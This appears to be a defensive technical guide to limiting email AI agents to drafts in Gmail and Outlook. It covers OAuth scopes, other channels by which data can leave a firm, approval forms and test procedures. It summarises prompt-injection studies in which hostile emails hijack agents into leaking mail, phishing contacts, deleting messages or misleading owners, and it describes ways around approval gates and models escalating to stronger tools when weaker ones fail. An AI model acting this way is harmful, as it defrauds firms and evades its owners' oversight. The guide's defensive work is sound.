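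The times for the first three apps include up to three business days for brand verification. Sensitive verification adds 10 business days, and restricted verification adds six weeks. Google doesn't make clear whether the six weeks include the security assessment. The shorter estimate assumes they do. The longer one adds a wait of up to 30 days for Leviathan's cheapest option and a week for the assessment itself, the time inbox.dog's took.

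inbox.dog puts its whole process at two to three weeks, well below Google's own estimate. But the same post also mentions months of correspondence with Google's reviewers, so other developers shouldn't rely on the lower figure.

The developer should also check the class of any other scope the add-on needs. An add-on written in Apps Script, Google's scripting platform, needs a further scope to contact a hosted model. *Overcome Gmail security assessment for GAS apps* (Das, 2019) quotes an email in which Google said that this scope had made an assessment necessary for an app with restricted Gmail scopes. Google added that the developer could avoid the assessment by giving up the restricted scopes, which the add-on in the table doesn't use.

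For a developer with 20 paying customers, a $675 assessment costs about $34 per customer each year, and a $6,000 one costs $300. An established product can easily cover the lower fee, but that fee is harder to justify for a reminder agent still looking for its first customers, especially when there is no fee for the version that sends mail without a check.

That developer can keep the human check without paying for an assessment. The agent can produce mailto links, which need no access to Gmail, or it can request only gmail.send, show each reminder in its own window and send it when the owner clicks. The second option is more convenient for two hundred customers, but the owner has to trust the developer's code to wait for the click.

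## Checking what a draft-only agent can still do

Neither Google's review nor the security assessment tests whether an assistant can send mail, so the developer has to. The developer also needs to know which harms a block on sending removes. For the firm's assistant, with the supplier's new bank details in the inbox, it removes these:

- The assistant cannot tell the supplier "we have updated your details" before anyone at the firm has had a chance to read the reply.
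- It cannot send mass mail. If a bug makes the reminder agent write to every customer instead of the ten who owe money, the mistake fills the Drafts folder and reaches nobody.
- An instruction hidden in an email cannot make it email the firm's invoices to a stranger or write to customers in the firm's name.

Several harms remain:

- The assistant can read whatever its permission covers. With gmail.readonly or Mail.ReadWrite, that is the whole mailbox, including payroll and password-reset emails, unless a broker shows it less.
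- It can change or delete mail where the permission allows. Mail.ReadWrite lets it delete the real supplier's warning, and gmail.compose lets it erase a draft the owner was writing.
- It can write a misleading draft that the owner then sends.
- It can mislead the owner directly. Asked whether the new bank details are genuine, a hijacked assistant could answer that the supplier confirmed them last week. It doesn't need permission to write or send mail to do that.

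### When the owner sends drafts unread

Draft-only access limits how much mail goes out and when, even if the owner sends every draft without reading it. Someone must press send on each message, so a hijacked assistant cannot email five hundred customers at three in the morning. It can leave five hundred drafts, but even a careless owner is likely to notice them. If the assistant drafts its reply to the supplier on Friday evening and the owner doesn't send it until Monday, the real supplier also has the weekend to phone about the hacked account.

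Draft-only access doesn't protect against a harmful draft that the owner sends without reading. This matters most in the bank-details fraud, where a single reply can be enough to cause harm. The firm needs a rule that someone phones the supplier before changing any bank details, however the request arrived and whoever wrote the reply. A broker could support the rule by leaving the To field empty on any reply that mentions bank details, so the owner would have to stop and fill it in.

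### Other permissions that let mail or data out

A reviewer who finds no sending permission in an agent's request should still check the rest of the request, because several other permissions can cause a message or file to leave the firm.

| Route | Google scope to look for | Microsoft permission to look for | What can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitations | calendar, calendar.events, calendar.events.owned or calendar.app.created | Calendars.ReadWrite | An email to each guest, with text the agent wrote |
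| File sharing | drive or drive.file | Files.ReadWrite or broader | A notice to the recipient, and access to the file |
| Automatic forwarding | gmail.settings.basic | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | Copies of mail that arrives later |
| Web access | None | None | Any text the agent puts in a web request |

**Calendar invitations** are the easiest channel to overlook. Google's Calendar API lets an app add guests and a description to an event and have Google notify all the guests, according to its *Events* reference page. A hijacked assistant could put the contents of an invoice in the description and invite the attacker. Notifications are off by default, but Google warns that some emails might go out anyway. The developer should make the calendar tool reject guests rather than rely on the notification setting.

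Outlook's server sends invitations to all of an event's attendees, up to 500 per event. An agent with the Calendars.ReadWrite permission can therefore send something close to mass mail, even without Mail.Send. An assistant that just checks when the owner is free needs only read access to the calendar.

**File sharing** can send a notice by email, and it also gives the recipient the file. Google's drive.file scope covers only files that the app created or that the user opened with it, while the drive scope covers all of the user's files. Apps sometimes request the wider scope anyway. According to *OAuthHub*, a 2026 paper on apps that collect more data than they need, Slack's add-on for Google Drive needs to create files and change who can open them, but it requests permission to see, edit, create and delete all of the user's files.

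Forwarding is more serious because it continues without the agent. An app with MailboxSettings.ReadWrite can create an inbox rule, and Microsoft's example rule forwards messages from a partner to another address. The rule stays in the mailbox after the owner revokes the app's access.

The consent wording doesn't help the reviewer here. An online catalogue of Graph permissions describes *MailboxSettings.ReadWrite* with the words "Does not include permission to send mail." This is true of the calls an app can make, but Outlook will forward mail for the app once the forwarding rule exists. Exchange Online normally blocks automatic forwarding to outside addresses, so the firm's administrator should check that this block is still on.

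An app needs the gmail.settings.basic scope to create Gmail filters, and Gmail normally forwards mail only to addresses the account has already confirmed. A separate scope, gmail.settings.sharing, covers more sensitive settings, including who can manage the user's mail. Google restricts it to administrative use by Workspace customers. A drafting assistant has no reason to request either scope.

**Web access** doesn't appear on the consent screen. A tool that opens web pages can carry text out of the mailbox in the address it requests, so an assistant with gmail.readonly and a browser can leak an invoice without sending an email. The reviewer has to check the tool list and the network settings of the computer that runs the assistant. If the firm uses a broker, that computer may need to reach only the broker and the company that hosts the model.

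### Experiments on hijacking email agents

These routes matter more often when an email can easily take control of an agent. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how easily this happens with four agent frameworks and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker could only send the victim an email. Emails that directly told the agent to do something harmful succeeded in about 5% to 8% of trials. When the email instead gave a false account of the mailbox's condition, so that the harmful action looked like routine maintenance, the attack succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (74%).

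They tried four kinds of harm, with 120 trials of each. The table gives their success rates and shows which harms depended on sending.

| Harm | Success rate | Did the attack need to send mail? |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing private mail to the attacker | 77% | Yes |
| Sending phishing emails to the victim's contacts | 68% | Yes |
| Giving the user a false answer | 79% | No |
| Flooding the Drafts folder or deleting mail | 71% | No |

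Of the 353 successful attacks, 173 ended with the agent sending an email. A working block on sending would have stopped those but not the other 180, about half the total. The most successful attack made the agent give a false answer, which an agent with read-only access could also do.

Wu and colleagues also tested 63 real email applications, using invented mail and accounts they controlled. They hijacked every one, in fewer than two attempts on average. Fifty-seven of them carried out mailbox operations without asking the user to confirm each operation.

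Defences that relied on wording (extra instructions to the model and markers around untrusted text) did little, leaving the attack success rate above 70%. Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls according to its task, reduced it to 27%. The researchers' own defence checked an email's claims against the real state of the mailbox before allowing an action, and it stopped all 480 attacks. However, they designed it for this particular attack, and a mail server can't check a supplier's false claim about a new bank account.

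Google requires anyone using its Workspace MCP servers to screen prompts and responses for injection attacks. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, four popular spam and phishing classifiers caught between 5% and 9% of the emails. They did not test Google's Model Armor, which may do better, but having a filter is not a good reason to grant send permission. Model Armor's logging, if turned on, also records everything the filter screens, so the log becomes another copy of the firm's mail.

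### A test on a spare mailbox

The developer should test the agent on a mailbox that contains no real mail. The procedure below follows the setup used by Wu and colleagues, who had one account for the victim and another for the attacker and judged each attack by its visible effects.

1. Create two mailboxes. Fill the first with invented supplier emails and invoices, and connect the assistant to it through the same consent screen that customers will use. The second stands in for the outside world.
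2. List the scopes in the token. Google's tokeninfo service returns them for a Google token. Microsoft returns them alongside a delegated token, and an application token for Graph lists them under "roles". Look for anything that allows sending, then for the permissions in the table of other routes.
3. Create a draft addressed to the second mailbox. This has to succeed, because an expired token would also cause the next step to fail and make the agent look safe.
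4. Try to send. Using the same token, call the provider's API directly to send the saved draft, then to send a new message.
5. Wait at least five minutes, then check the second mailbox and the original draft.
6. Read the audit log and compare it with what happened.

The developer should make these calls with a short script, because a model's refusal to send mail doesn't show that the model is unable to send it. To test a broker, the script sends its requests to the broker with the assistant's key.

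| Setup | Create a draft | Try to send | Second mailbox | What stops sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph with Mail.ReadWrite and no Mail.Send | 201 Created | 403, and the draft stays where it was | Empty | Microsoft's server |
| Gmail with gmail.compose | 200 OK | 200 OK, and the message gets the SENT label | The message arrives | Nothing in Gmail |
| Gmail behind a broker | The broker saves it | The broker refuses | Empty | The broker's code |

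If the Gmail token sends the message, as expected, any limit on sending lies in the software around the token, and the developer then has to test that software. With an MCP server, this means calling the send tool by name even if it isn't on the list the server gives the model, because the server might still run a tool it hides. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, warns that common agent frameworks confuse offering a tool with authorising its use.

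A broker needs two further checks. First, the developer should call Gmail directly with the assistant's key, which Gmail should reject with a 401 error because it isn't a Google token. Second, the developer should use the assistant's own account on its computer to search for any Google token left in files or settings. If there is one, the table's second row applies to the firm again.

The broker's log should contain the saved draft and the refused request, with no token in either entry. For Outlook, an administrator can turn on Microsoft Graph activity logs, which record each request and its response code, so the failed attempts should appear there with a 403 code. A Google Workspace administrator can search Gmail's log for the sent message. An ordinary Gmail account has no comparable log, so the developer has to rely on the Sent folder and the second mailbox.

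**Testing the other routes.** The developer should use the assistant's credentials to try to invite the second mailbox to a meeting, share a file with it and create a rule that forwards mail to it. The assistant can test web access by trying to open a page on a server whose logs the developer can read. The developer can check for leftover forwarding rules in Outlook with the call described in Microsoft's *List rules*, which needs the MailboxSettings.Read permission. A separate token should hold that permission so that the test doesn't widen the assistant's access.

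The developer should also test the complete agent with hostile emails. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset of attacks from a contest in which people tried to hijack an email assistant. One failed attack proves little, because the real applications were breached in fewer than two attempts on average. The test should also include ordinary supplier emails, since an owner whose broker keeps rejecting legitimate replies will soon look for a way around it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such controls by their false refusals, delays and burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop.

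The results hold only for the setup the developer tested. They can change with a new scope, a software update or a new skill, which is a package of instructions and code that teaches an agent a task. *SkillScope* (2026) found that 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, nearly one in ten, took actions beyond what the user's task required. Outlook developers should also repeat the test in January 2027, using Mail.ReadWrite to try to change the text of a received email. Microsoft will start blocking such changes on 31 December 2026, according to its *Breaking Change Ahead* (2026).

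### Whether models choose the narrower tool

A developer who gives an agent both a draft tool and a send tool relies on the model to pick the safer one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on this kind of choice. In each of 544 invented scenarios, a model had six tools that could all do the job, three of them with more power than needed. The researchers also made the less powerful tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error, to see whether the model would retry or switch to a more powerful one.

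Six of the eleven models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 65%. GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%, but it also chose powerful tools more often after weaker ones failed. It chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An email agent with access to a send tool could likewise use it if saving a draft timed out twice.

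Yang and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the prompt, but these gave only limited protection once tools began to fail. Further training the models to prefer the weaker tool unless a stronger one was necessary substantially reduced how often they chose the stronger one needlessly.

Models are also unreliable at choosing OAuth permissions. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) gave five models a list of planned calls to services such as Gmail and Outlook and asked for the smallest set of scopes that would cover them. The three proprietary models found it 70% to 83% of the time, and the two open models found it 20% to 34% of the time.

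Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services and found six with more access than their listed actions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector listed only actions for reading mail, but its permissions covered 50 Gmail methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods included ones for changing and deleting mail.

A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, built tasks from Microsoft's and Google's published permission tables and looked for the least access that would complete each one. About 30% of Graph tasks and 3% of Google tasks had two or more minimal sets, each allowing something the others didn't. When Xu gave six recent models a list of options, which is much easier than working out a minimal set, they picked one of the minimal sets in 99% of decisions. But in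 22% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk.

The firm faces the same kind of choice between Mail.Send and Mail.ReadWrite for its reminder agent. It can't decide by counting permissions, so the person approving the request should see both options.

MiniScope, rather than the model, calculates the smallest set of scopes for a task. It asks the user to approve any new ones and holds the real credentials so that it can check every call. This added 1% to 6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for approval on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was.

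On Gmail, though, MiniScope would not limit an agent to drafts. It groups calls by Google's scopes, so an owner who approved gmail.compose to save a draft would also be approving sending it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't stop misuse within an approved scope, and suggest extending it to check individual methods. The firm's broker already does this by allowing drafts.create and blocking drafts.send.

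*Beyond OAuth* (2026) goes further and proposes authorising the exact operation a task calls for, including details such as the recipient. In its tests, the system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that requests in ordinary language can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may include more than the user meant. Even a perfect version would not catch the bank-details fraud, because an owner who believed the supplier's email and told the assistant to confirm the change would have authorised that reply.

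## Adding sending later, with approval of each message

Suppose the assistant has written good drafts for six months, and the owner is tired of opening Gmail to send replies that say only "thank you, we have received your invoice". The owner wants the assistant to ask once and then send them itself.

If the firm's mail is in Outlook, the developer has to request Mail.Send, so someone at the firm sees a new consent screen and can refuse. In Gmail, the assistant's token can already send because gmail.compose allows it, so the developer only has to give the model another tool. Google and Anthropic both added sending to their Gmail tools for AI agents during 2026.

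### Google's hosted Gmail server

Google's Gmail MCP server began as a tool for reading, drafting and labelling mail, released to developers as a preview on 22 April. Google's *New* (2026), a post of 1 May announcing a public preview, described the Gmail server as drafting and searching mail, while a companion server for Google Chat could already send replies.

On 9 August, Google's setup guide for the Gmail server listed nine tools, including one for creating drafts and four for applying labels. None sent mail. The guide told developers to request the gmail.readonly and gmail.compose scopes, which allowed sending but, under the Gmail API's rules, did not allow applying labels.

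Google made the server generally available on 24 November. Two days later, Smith (2026) reported in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* that the server still couldn't send, reply, forward or change an existing draft. Google had built tools for all of these but stated on its quota page that they "require partner access and aren't generally available".

By 29 November, Google's guide listed 30 tools, including send_message, reply and forward. The 4 December version lists the same tools and doesn't mention partner access. A developer can get the current list from the server with a command in Google's *MCP Reference*. The only sure way to test whether sending works is to call a sending tool from a spare mailbox, because a call can fail even after the list has loaded.

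The guide now also requires gmail.modify, and gmail.settings.basic if the agent creates filters. A user who had granted only the two August scopes had already allowed sending by accepting gmail.compose, but the added scopes would bring up a new consent screen, and the user might reasonably think they were allowing sending for the first time.

### Claude's Gmail connector

On 18 August, Anthropic added sending to the Gmail connector for its assistant Claude. Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors* now lists sending, replying and forwarding alongside drafting. It also says that Google's consent screen mentions permission to send.

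The help page doesn't address whether people who had connected Gmail before August had to consent again. If the connector could already save drafts, its token included a scope that also allowed sending, so Google would have had no reason to ask for consent again unless Anthropic requested a new scope.

Anthropic's documentation is also inconsistent about what the connector can do. A separate setup page, still online on 1 December, describes it as read-only and unable to create, send or modify mail. The help page is almost certainly current, because it reflects the August change and explains the sending settings in detail. An administrator who relied on the setup page could approve the connector for reading and unknowingly give employees one that can email customers.

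### New tools without a new consent screen

Once the firm's owner has accepted gmail.compose, the maker of a Gmail product that only drafts emails can add a tool to send them, and Google won't ask the owner for permission again.

The assistant may get a sending tool without the developer adding it. One selling point of Google's hosted servers, according to *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026), is that agents that look up their tools at runtime get Google's improvements automatically. An assistant that got create_draft this way in August may also get send_message in December with the same code, even though nobody at the firm or the developer's company chose to add it.

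To prevent this, the developer can keep a list of permitted tools by name and ignore anything else the server offers. Code that gets hold of the token can still bypass the list, but the list stops an update at Google from changing what the model can do. When the developer adds sending, it should be off for each customer until that customer turns it on. A customer can put this requirement in the contract.

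### How Google's approval form works

Google now asks users to confirm certain actions, such as sending email, changing shared calendar events and trashing files, before its MCP servers carry them out. These confirmations use elicitation, a part of the MCP standard that lets a server request information from the user through the client, the AI application they are using. According to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), a server can either send a form or direct the user to a web page, and Google uses forms.

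For the reply to the supplier, it works like this:

1. The assistant calls the reply tool with the text "we have updated your details".
2. Google's server holds the email back and returns a confirmation form.
3. The client shows the form to the owner, makes clear which server is asking, and offers a way to decline or cancel.
4. The owner answers, and the client passes the answer to Google.
5. If the owner approved, the server sends the reply. If not, the reply goes nowhere.

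An injected instruction can still make the assistant call the tool, but it then needs a yes from outside the model.

Google's setup guide doesn't specify what the form shows. If it showed only the recipient and subject, the owner would approve the reply without seeing the sentence about bank details. A developer can test this by having the assistant write a long reply with a second recipient, an attachment and that sentence at the end, then checking whether the form shows all three.

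Accounts also differ on which emails need approval. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) lists sending emails as needing approval and gives no exceptions. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) describes administrator-set rules that require confirmation for mail leaving the organisation, while drafting remains automatic.

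If mail between colleagues goes out without an approval form, a hijacked assistant could write to the firm's bookkeeper from the owner's address and say that the supplier's new account is confirmed. That may work better than any email to the supplier, because the bookkeeper makes the payments. So the developer should test a message to a colleague as well as one to an outsider.

### Clients that cannot show the form

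Google offers the Gmail server at two endpoints. The main one, /mcp/v1, has all the tools and is for clients that can show forms. The other, /mcp/v1self, is a fallback for clients that can't, and offers only the tools and results that work without a form under Google's default policy. Google added the fallback recently, as its reference page listed only /mcp/v1 on 9 September.

Sending needs a form, so /mcp/v1self should include create_draft but not the sending tools. For a developer who wants a draft-only assistant, this fallback may be a better choice than the endpoint Google recommends. The tool list is still worth checking, because the default policy could change. Using the fallback also doesn't narrow the token's permissions, so the same token would also work at /mcp/v1 or with the ordinary Gmail API.

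When an assistant works overnight, its client could show an approval form, but nobody is awake to answer it. Organisations often run such software through a service account (an identity that belongs to a program) with domain-wide delegation, which lets the program act as users across the organisation. Google's server returns approval forms to service accounts too, so an unattended assistant can carry out only the actions that need no approval. It could save replies as drafts overnight but not send those that require confirmation.

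That is close to draft-only access, and Google's MCP server enforces it. But the firm has to hold a more dangerous credential. Someone who stole the service account's key could get tokens for every mailbox the delegation covers and use them with the Gmail API, where no form appears.

### Approval in Claude

Claude has its own confirmation step, which Anthropic's software enforces. By default, Claude asks before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. In Auto mode, it can do so without asking, unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. The reply to the supplier would be hard to flag because it is polite, contains no secrets and answers an email from a known address.

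To approve every email, a user can switch from Auto mode to Manual, or set the sending tools to "Always ask" where Claude offers that option. On Team and Enterprise plans, organisation owners decide whether members may let these actions run without asking each time.

Users can also turn off individual tools, so they could disable sending and keep drafting. The help page mentions organisations that block Claude from reading email, which suggests that owners can block sending for everyone too. Anthropic's software would then enforce the draft-only limit, and Google's consent screen would not change.

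Some products rely on the model to request approval. The FastMCP library, for example, gives developers a card with Approve and Reject buttons, which the user sees only if the model calls for it. FastMCP's documentation calls this "an advisory gate, not an enforcement mechanism", because the model could go ahead without waiting for an answer. The documentation tells developers who need a firm block to put the approval step in the server.

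Google's form and a client's own prompt can both appear for the same email. Google advises developers to keep the client's permission rules, but lets them reduce duplicate prompts on /mcp/v1. An owner who has to click twice for every email will probably stop reading at least one of the prompts. The developer should make sure that Google's form shows as much of the message as the client's prompt does before removing that prompt.

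### Getting around an approval

Google's server waits for approval but relies on the client to get it from a person. *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (2026) describes a setting in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that turns off the agent's approvals and automatically accepts every such form. With that setting on, the server could receive an approval that no person gave.

Agents that run in a terminal need a similar check. Google's new command-line tool for Workspace prompts for confirmation before sending, according to Help Net Security. The developer should make sure that an agent that types commands can't also type the confirmation.

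A thief with a copy of the assistant's token wouldn't need any of these tricks, because they could call messages.send on the ordinary Gmail API and Google would send the email without a form. Someone who got the Google token behind Claude's confirmation could bypass it in the same way.

Google has acknowledged that a token is weak evidence of what a user wants. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* quotes the company as saying it built the older APIs "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". This fits the guess that Google combined drafting and sending in one scope because it was designing for ordinary mail programs.

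From 1 February 2027, Google will require AI agents to use its MCP servers or command-line tool, while conventional apps can keep calling the older APIs. This requirement may not stop the thief. Gerke reports in *Google zieht die Zügel an* that agents which still call the older APIs directly will be held to the free tier's quotas. That suggests Google will slow such calls rather than refuse them, and a free quota is probably enough to forward ten invoices. Other reports mention technical enforcement but don't describe it. A developer can check whether direct calls still work in February by repeating the direct sending test with the agent's token.

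### What the February rule means for the broker

The new rule also affects the firm's draft-only broker, which calls the Gmail API directly. The terms Smith quotes cover any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent", and the broker acts on the assistant's requests. Read literally, the terms require the broker to use Google's server from February.

The broker can still hold the token and offer the assistant the same four operations, but carry them out with Google's search_threads, get_message, create_draft and update_draft tools. It would never call send_message, reply or forward. If a bug made it call one of them, Google's server would return a form, and the broker should be written to decline every form about sending. The firm would then have two safeguards against the assistant sending an unwanted email, as long as the token stayed inside the broker.

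The broker detects the owner's edits by comparing message IDs, so the developer has to check that Google's draft tools return them. Google's server also rejects an OAuth client (the registration that identifies an app to Google) unless the developer has marked it as belonging to an AI agent. Some existing clients can't be marked this way. A developer with one of these would need a new client, and customers would have to sign in again.

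### Approval compared with drafts

In the table, the draft column assumes that the assistant has only Mail.ReadWrite in Outlook or works through the broker in Gmail.

| | A draft the owner sends | Google's approval form | Claude's confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The whole message, in its conversation | Whatever the form contains and the client displays | Whatever Claude displays |
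| Can the person edit the text? | Yes | Google's guide doesn't mention editing | Anthropic's help page doesn't mention editing |
| What stops an unapproved email | Microsoft's server, or the broker | Google's MCP server | Anthropic's software |
| Can someone turn it off? | Only by granting Mail.Send or changing the broker | User and administrator policies affect when it appears, and some clients can answer it automatically | Yes, with Auto mode, unless the organisation requires approval |
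| Can a stolen token send? | Not in Outlook; in Gmail, a token taken from the broker can | Yes, through the Gmail API | Yes, if the thief gets the Google token |

Sending with approval saves the owner from having to leave the assistant, find the draft in Gmail and send it there. Instead, the owner reads the message in the assistant's window and clicks once. For a two-line acknowledgement, opening Gmail and finding the draft may take longer than reading it.

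Sending with approval also lets the assistant finish a job. Suppose the owner asks it to acknowledge an invoice, label the email "Answered" and enter the amount in the accounts. If the assistant can only draft the acknowledgement, it doesn't know whether or when the owner will send it. It can either label the email "Answered" before the reply has gone out, or keep checking the mailbox until the owner sends it. With approval, the assistant learns the outcome straight away and can move on to the label.

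Approval can also leave a better record. Google logs both the agent's action and the user's approval, according to Mynavi News, so the firm can later show that the assistant wrote an email and someone approved it. A draft that the owner sends from Gmail looks like any other email the owner wrote, unless the broker keeps its own log.

The main argument for drafts is that the owner reads the message in the conversation it answers, next to the supplier's email and older messages that may show different bank details. Claude's approval prompt appears in a chat with the same assistant that wrote the reply. If the supplier's email has hijacked that assistant, the assistant can introduce the prompt with "this just thanks them for the invoice". Wu and colleagues' most successful attack was of this kind.

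Drafts are also easier to correct. An owner who likes a reply except for "we have updated your details" can delete those words. If the approval prompt doesn't allow editing, the owner has to decline, explain the problem and wait for another version, and someone in a hurry may approve the first one instead. A draft can also wait until the owner has phoned the supplier, whereas an approved email is sent immediately.

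Google plans to add approvals that last for a limited time, Help Net Security reports. This would spare the reminder agent's owner from answering two hundred forms. But a one-hour approval could cover whatever the agent sends in that hour, including an email that an attacker asked for, so such approvals would suit an agent that reads no incoming mail much better than one that answers suppliers.

The firm can use both methods. Acknowledgements and payment reminders are well suited to sending with approval, especially if the software fills in a fixed text and the model chooses only the invoice. Any reply about bank details, payments or changes of address should stay a draft. The firm's software has to apply that rule, because an injected instruction could cause the model to classify a reply about bank details as a routine acknowledgement.

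### What a Workspace administrator can block

In a firm that uses Google Workspace, an administrator can limit agents for everyone. The settings are in the Admin console, under the security settings for APIs. They let the administrator manage agents' access, set approval rules, review what agents have done and revoke their access. Google began introducing the controls on 24 November and expected the rollout to take about two weeks.

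Google's approval forms apply even to ordinary Gmail accounts, which have no administrator, and to Google's new personal mode, in which owners connect an AI application to their own account without having Google verify an app.

**Blocking an app.** Administrators can decide which outside apps may use the organisation's Google data. They should check the setting in their own Admin console rather than assume that Google blocks unknown apps, because descriptions of the default differ. Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests* describes unconfigured apps as blocked by default, but Harshawat's *Restrict Gmail API Access in Google Workspace* describes a default under which any app can ask users for access to Gmail.

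**Limiting scopes.** For what it calls work agents, Google has three levels of access, and it describes access for apps as similar:

- Trusted, which covers all Workspace services, including restricted ones
- Specific Google data, which covers only the scopes that the administrator chooses
- Blocked

When Google blocks Claude's connectors, Anthropic tells administrators to mark Claude as Trusted. That is the broadest level, so the narrower one is worth trying first, though Anthropic doesn't say on its help page whether the connectors work with it.

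Gmail has no draft-only scope, so the administrator can't use these levels to allow drafting alone.

An administrator can leave drafting automatic and require a person to confirm each email sent outside the organisation. According to Google's guide, a user's approval never overrides an administrator's block. But the guide doesn't establish whether an administrator can block the three sending tools while leaving create_draft on.

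Google also applies the organisation's data loss prevention rules to agents. These rules can block a message that contains particular kinds of information, such as account numbers. They might catch an email with the firm's invoices attached, but not one that says only "We have updated your details", because it contains no such information.

Google plans to let administrators block outside agents from accessing particular emails, files and folders. The firm could use this to block its assistant from payroll and password-reset emails without needing a broker, but it wouldn't separate permission to draft from permission to send.

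An administrator who wants Google to guarantee that an agent can't send mail still has to deny the agent every scope that allows drafting. The owner can then send replies from a compose link instead.

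## What email agents request in practice

Developers commonly request more access than an agent needs to read mail and write drafts. Of 11 sampled ways to connect an agent to Gmail, eight use broader scopes than that work requires, and all 11 produce a token that can send mail. Of 13 sampled ways to connect one to Outlook, nine include Mail.Send in the permissions for their full feature set, although a draft-only agent doesn't need it.

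For an ordinary app that reads mail and writes drafts, the narrowest request is gmail.readonly with gmail.compose in Gmail, and Mail.ReadWrite without Mail.Send in Microsoft Graph. Many products also label, delete or send mail, so a broader request isn't always careless. A request is too broad if a smaller set of permissions would cover the features the maker advertises.

There appears to be no census of email agents and their permissions. This sample includes the best-known assistants, several automation platforms and a few MCP servers, all chosen because their documentation, code or users list the permissions. It isn't random and omits makers who publish nothing, so the proportions may not hold for email agents in general. The comparison dates from 5 December 2026, though Arcade's documentation is from January. A live consent screen may differ from the documentation, and neither shows what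 the software does with its access.

### What Gmail products request

ChatGPT's Gmail app uses gmail.modify, the only Gmail scope listed in OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's Google apps, *适用于 ChatGPT 的 Google 应用*. According to *How to Connect Gmail to ChatGPT* (2026) by Drag, which sells shared inboxes, the app searches and summarises mail, drafts replies and, since June 2026, sends replies that the user approves. It doesn't file or delete anything. If that is still accurate, gmail.readonly and gmail.compose would be enough, because gmail.compose covers both drafting and sending.

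According to OpenAI, administrators of a ChatGPT workspace can turn off individual actions, and ChatGPT then requests only the scopes that the remaining actions need. This probably changes little on Gmail, because OpenAI lists no narrower Gmail scope that ChatGPT could request instead. An administrator who turns off sending therefore removes the tool, but the token still permits sending. Since 28 August, users can also connect several Google accounts at once. Each added account extends the same access to another mailbox, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026).

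Arcade, a company that supplies ready-made tools for agents, makes it easier to request only the permissions an agent uses. Its *Gmail* page lists the scopes each tool needs and has a picker that works out the combined scopes for the tools a developer selects. An agent that only lists emails and writes drafts, for example, needs just gmail.readonly and gmail.compose. The page also gives gmail.send as the scope for sending a saved draft, but Google doesn't accept that scope for that call. Few developers would run into this mistake, because it would cause an error only in an agent that sends drafts but has no permission to write them.

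Some products request scopes that add nothing. *Sema4.ai Google Workspace integration* describes a connection for business agents that uses three Gmail scopes and explains each one: gmail.readonly for reading, gmail.modify for drafts and labels, and gmail.send for sending. But gmail.modify alone allows all of these actions. An owner who refused only gmail.send on Google's consent screen, to stop the agent from sending, would still have granted a token that can send.

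An open-source Gmail server for Codex, listed in the Glama directory, also requests the overlapping permissions gmail.modify, gmail.compose and gmail.send by default. It saves drafts immediately but holds outgoing email until the caller runs the gmail_pending_action_confirm tool. The caller is normally the model, so a hijacked model could confirm its own email unless Codex asks the user before running the tool.

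Caddey's *ChatGPT with Gmail*, a tutorial for connecting the two through Caddey's service, has the user approve mail.google.com for five actions: listing messages, reading them, creating drafts, sending drafts and changing labels. The gmail.modify scope covers all five. Cequence's *Google Workspace Gmail MCP server*, a setup guide from a company that sells a gateway for AI agents, lists five scopes, including mail.google.com, which covers everything the other four allow. Veryfront's *Gmail*, from a platform for building AI apps, lists 30 tools and requests only gmail.modify. Some tools label messages or move them to the trash, so no narrower scope would be enough.

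n8n, a platform for building automated workflows, uses one standard credential for its Gmail steps. In *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a user reports that Google detected gmail.readonly, gmail.modify, gmail.compose and full Gmail access on their app's consent screen.

The add-on Ai Mails makes the narrowest request in the sample. Its listing in Google's Marketplace is titled *Chat GPT for Gmail™*, but it is separate from ChatGPT's own Gmail app. It can manage drafts and send emails when the user interacts with it, and can view messages while it is running. Since the user opens an email and clicks "Draft Reply", the add-on could probably read the message with gmail.addons.current.message.action instead, a scope Google doesn't class as sensitive.

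The table also includes the two-tool MCP server and the Workspace extension for Gemini CLI, both open-source projects from the comparison of draft-only designs.

| Product | What it does with mail | Gmail scopes | Would a narrower set do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cequence | Reads, drafts, sends, labels, deletes | gmail.readonly, gmail.compose, gmail.send, gmail.modify, mail.google.com | Yes, gmail.modify, unless the agent permanently deletes mail |
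| n8n, standard credential | Whatever the user builds | gmail.readonly, gmail.modify, gmail.compose, mail.google.com | Yes, gmail.modify, unless the workflow permanently deletes mail |
| Caddey | Reads, drafts, sends drafts, labels | mail.google.com | Yes, gmail.modify |
| ChatGPT | Reads, drafts, sends approved replies | gmail.modify | Yes, gmail.readonly and gmail.compose |
| Sema4.ai | Reads, drafts, sends, labels | gmail.readonly, gmail.modify, gmail.send | gmail.modify alone gives the same access |
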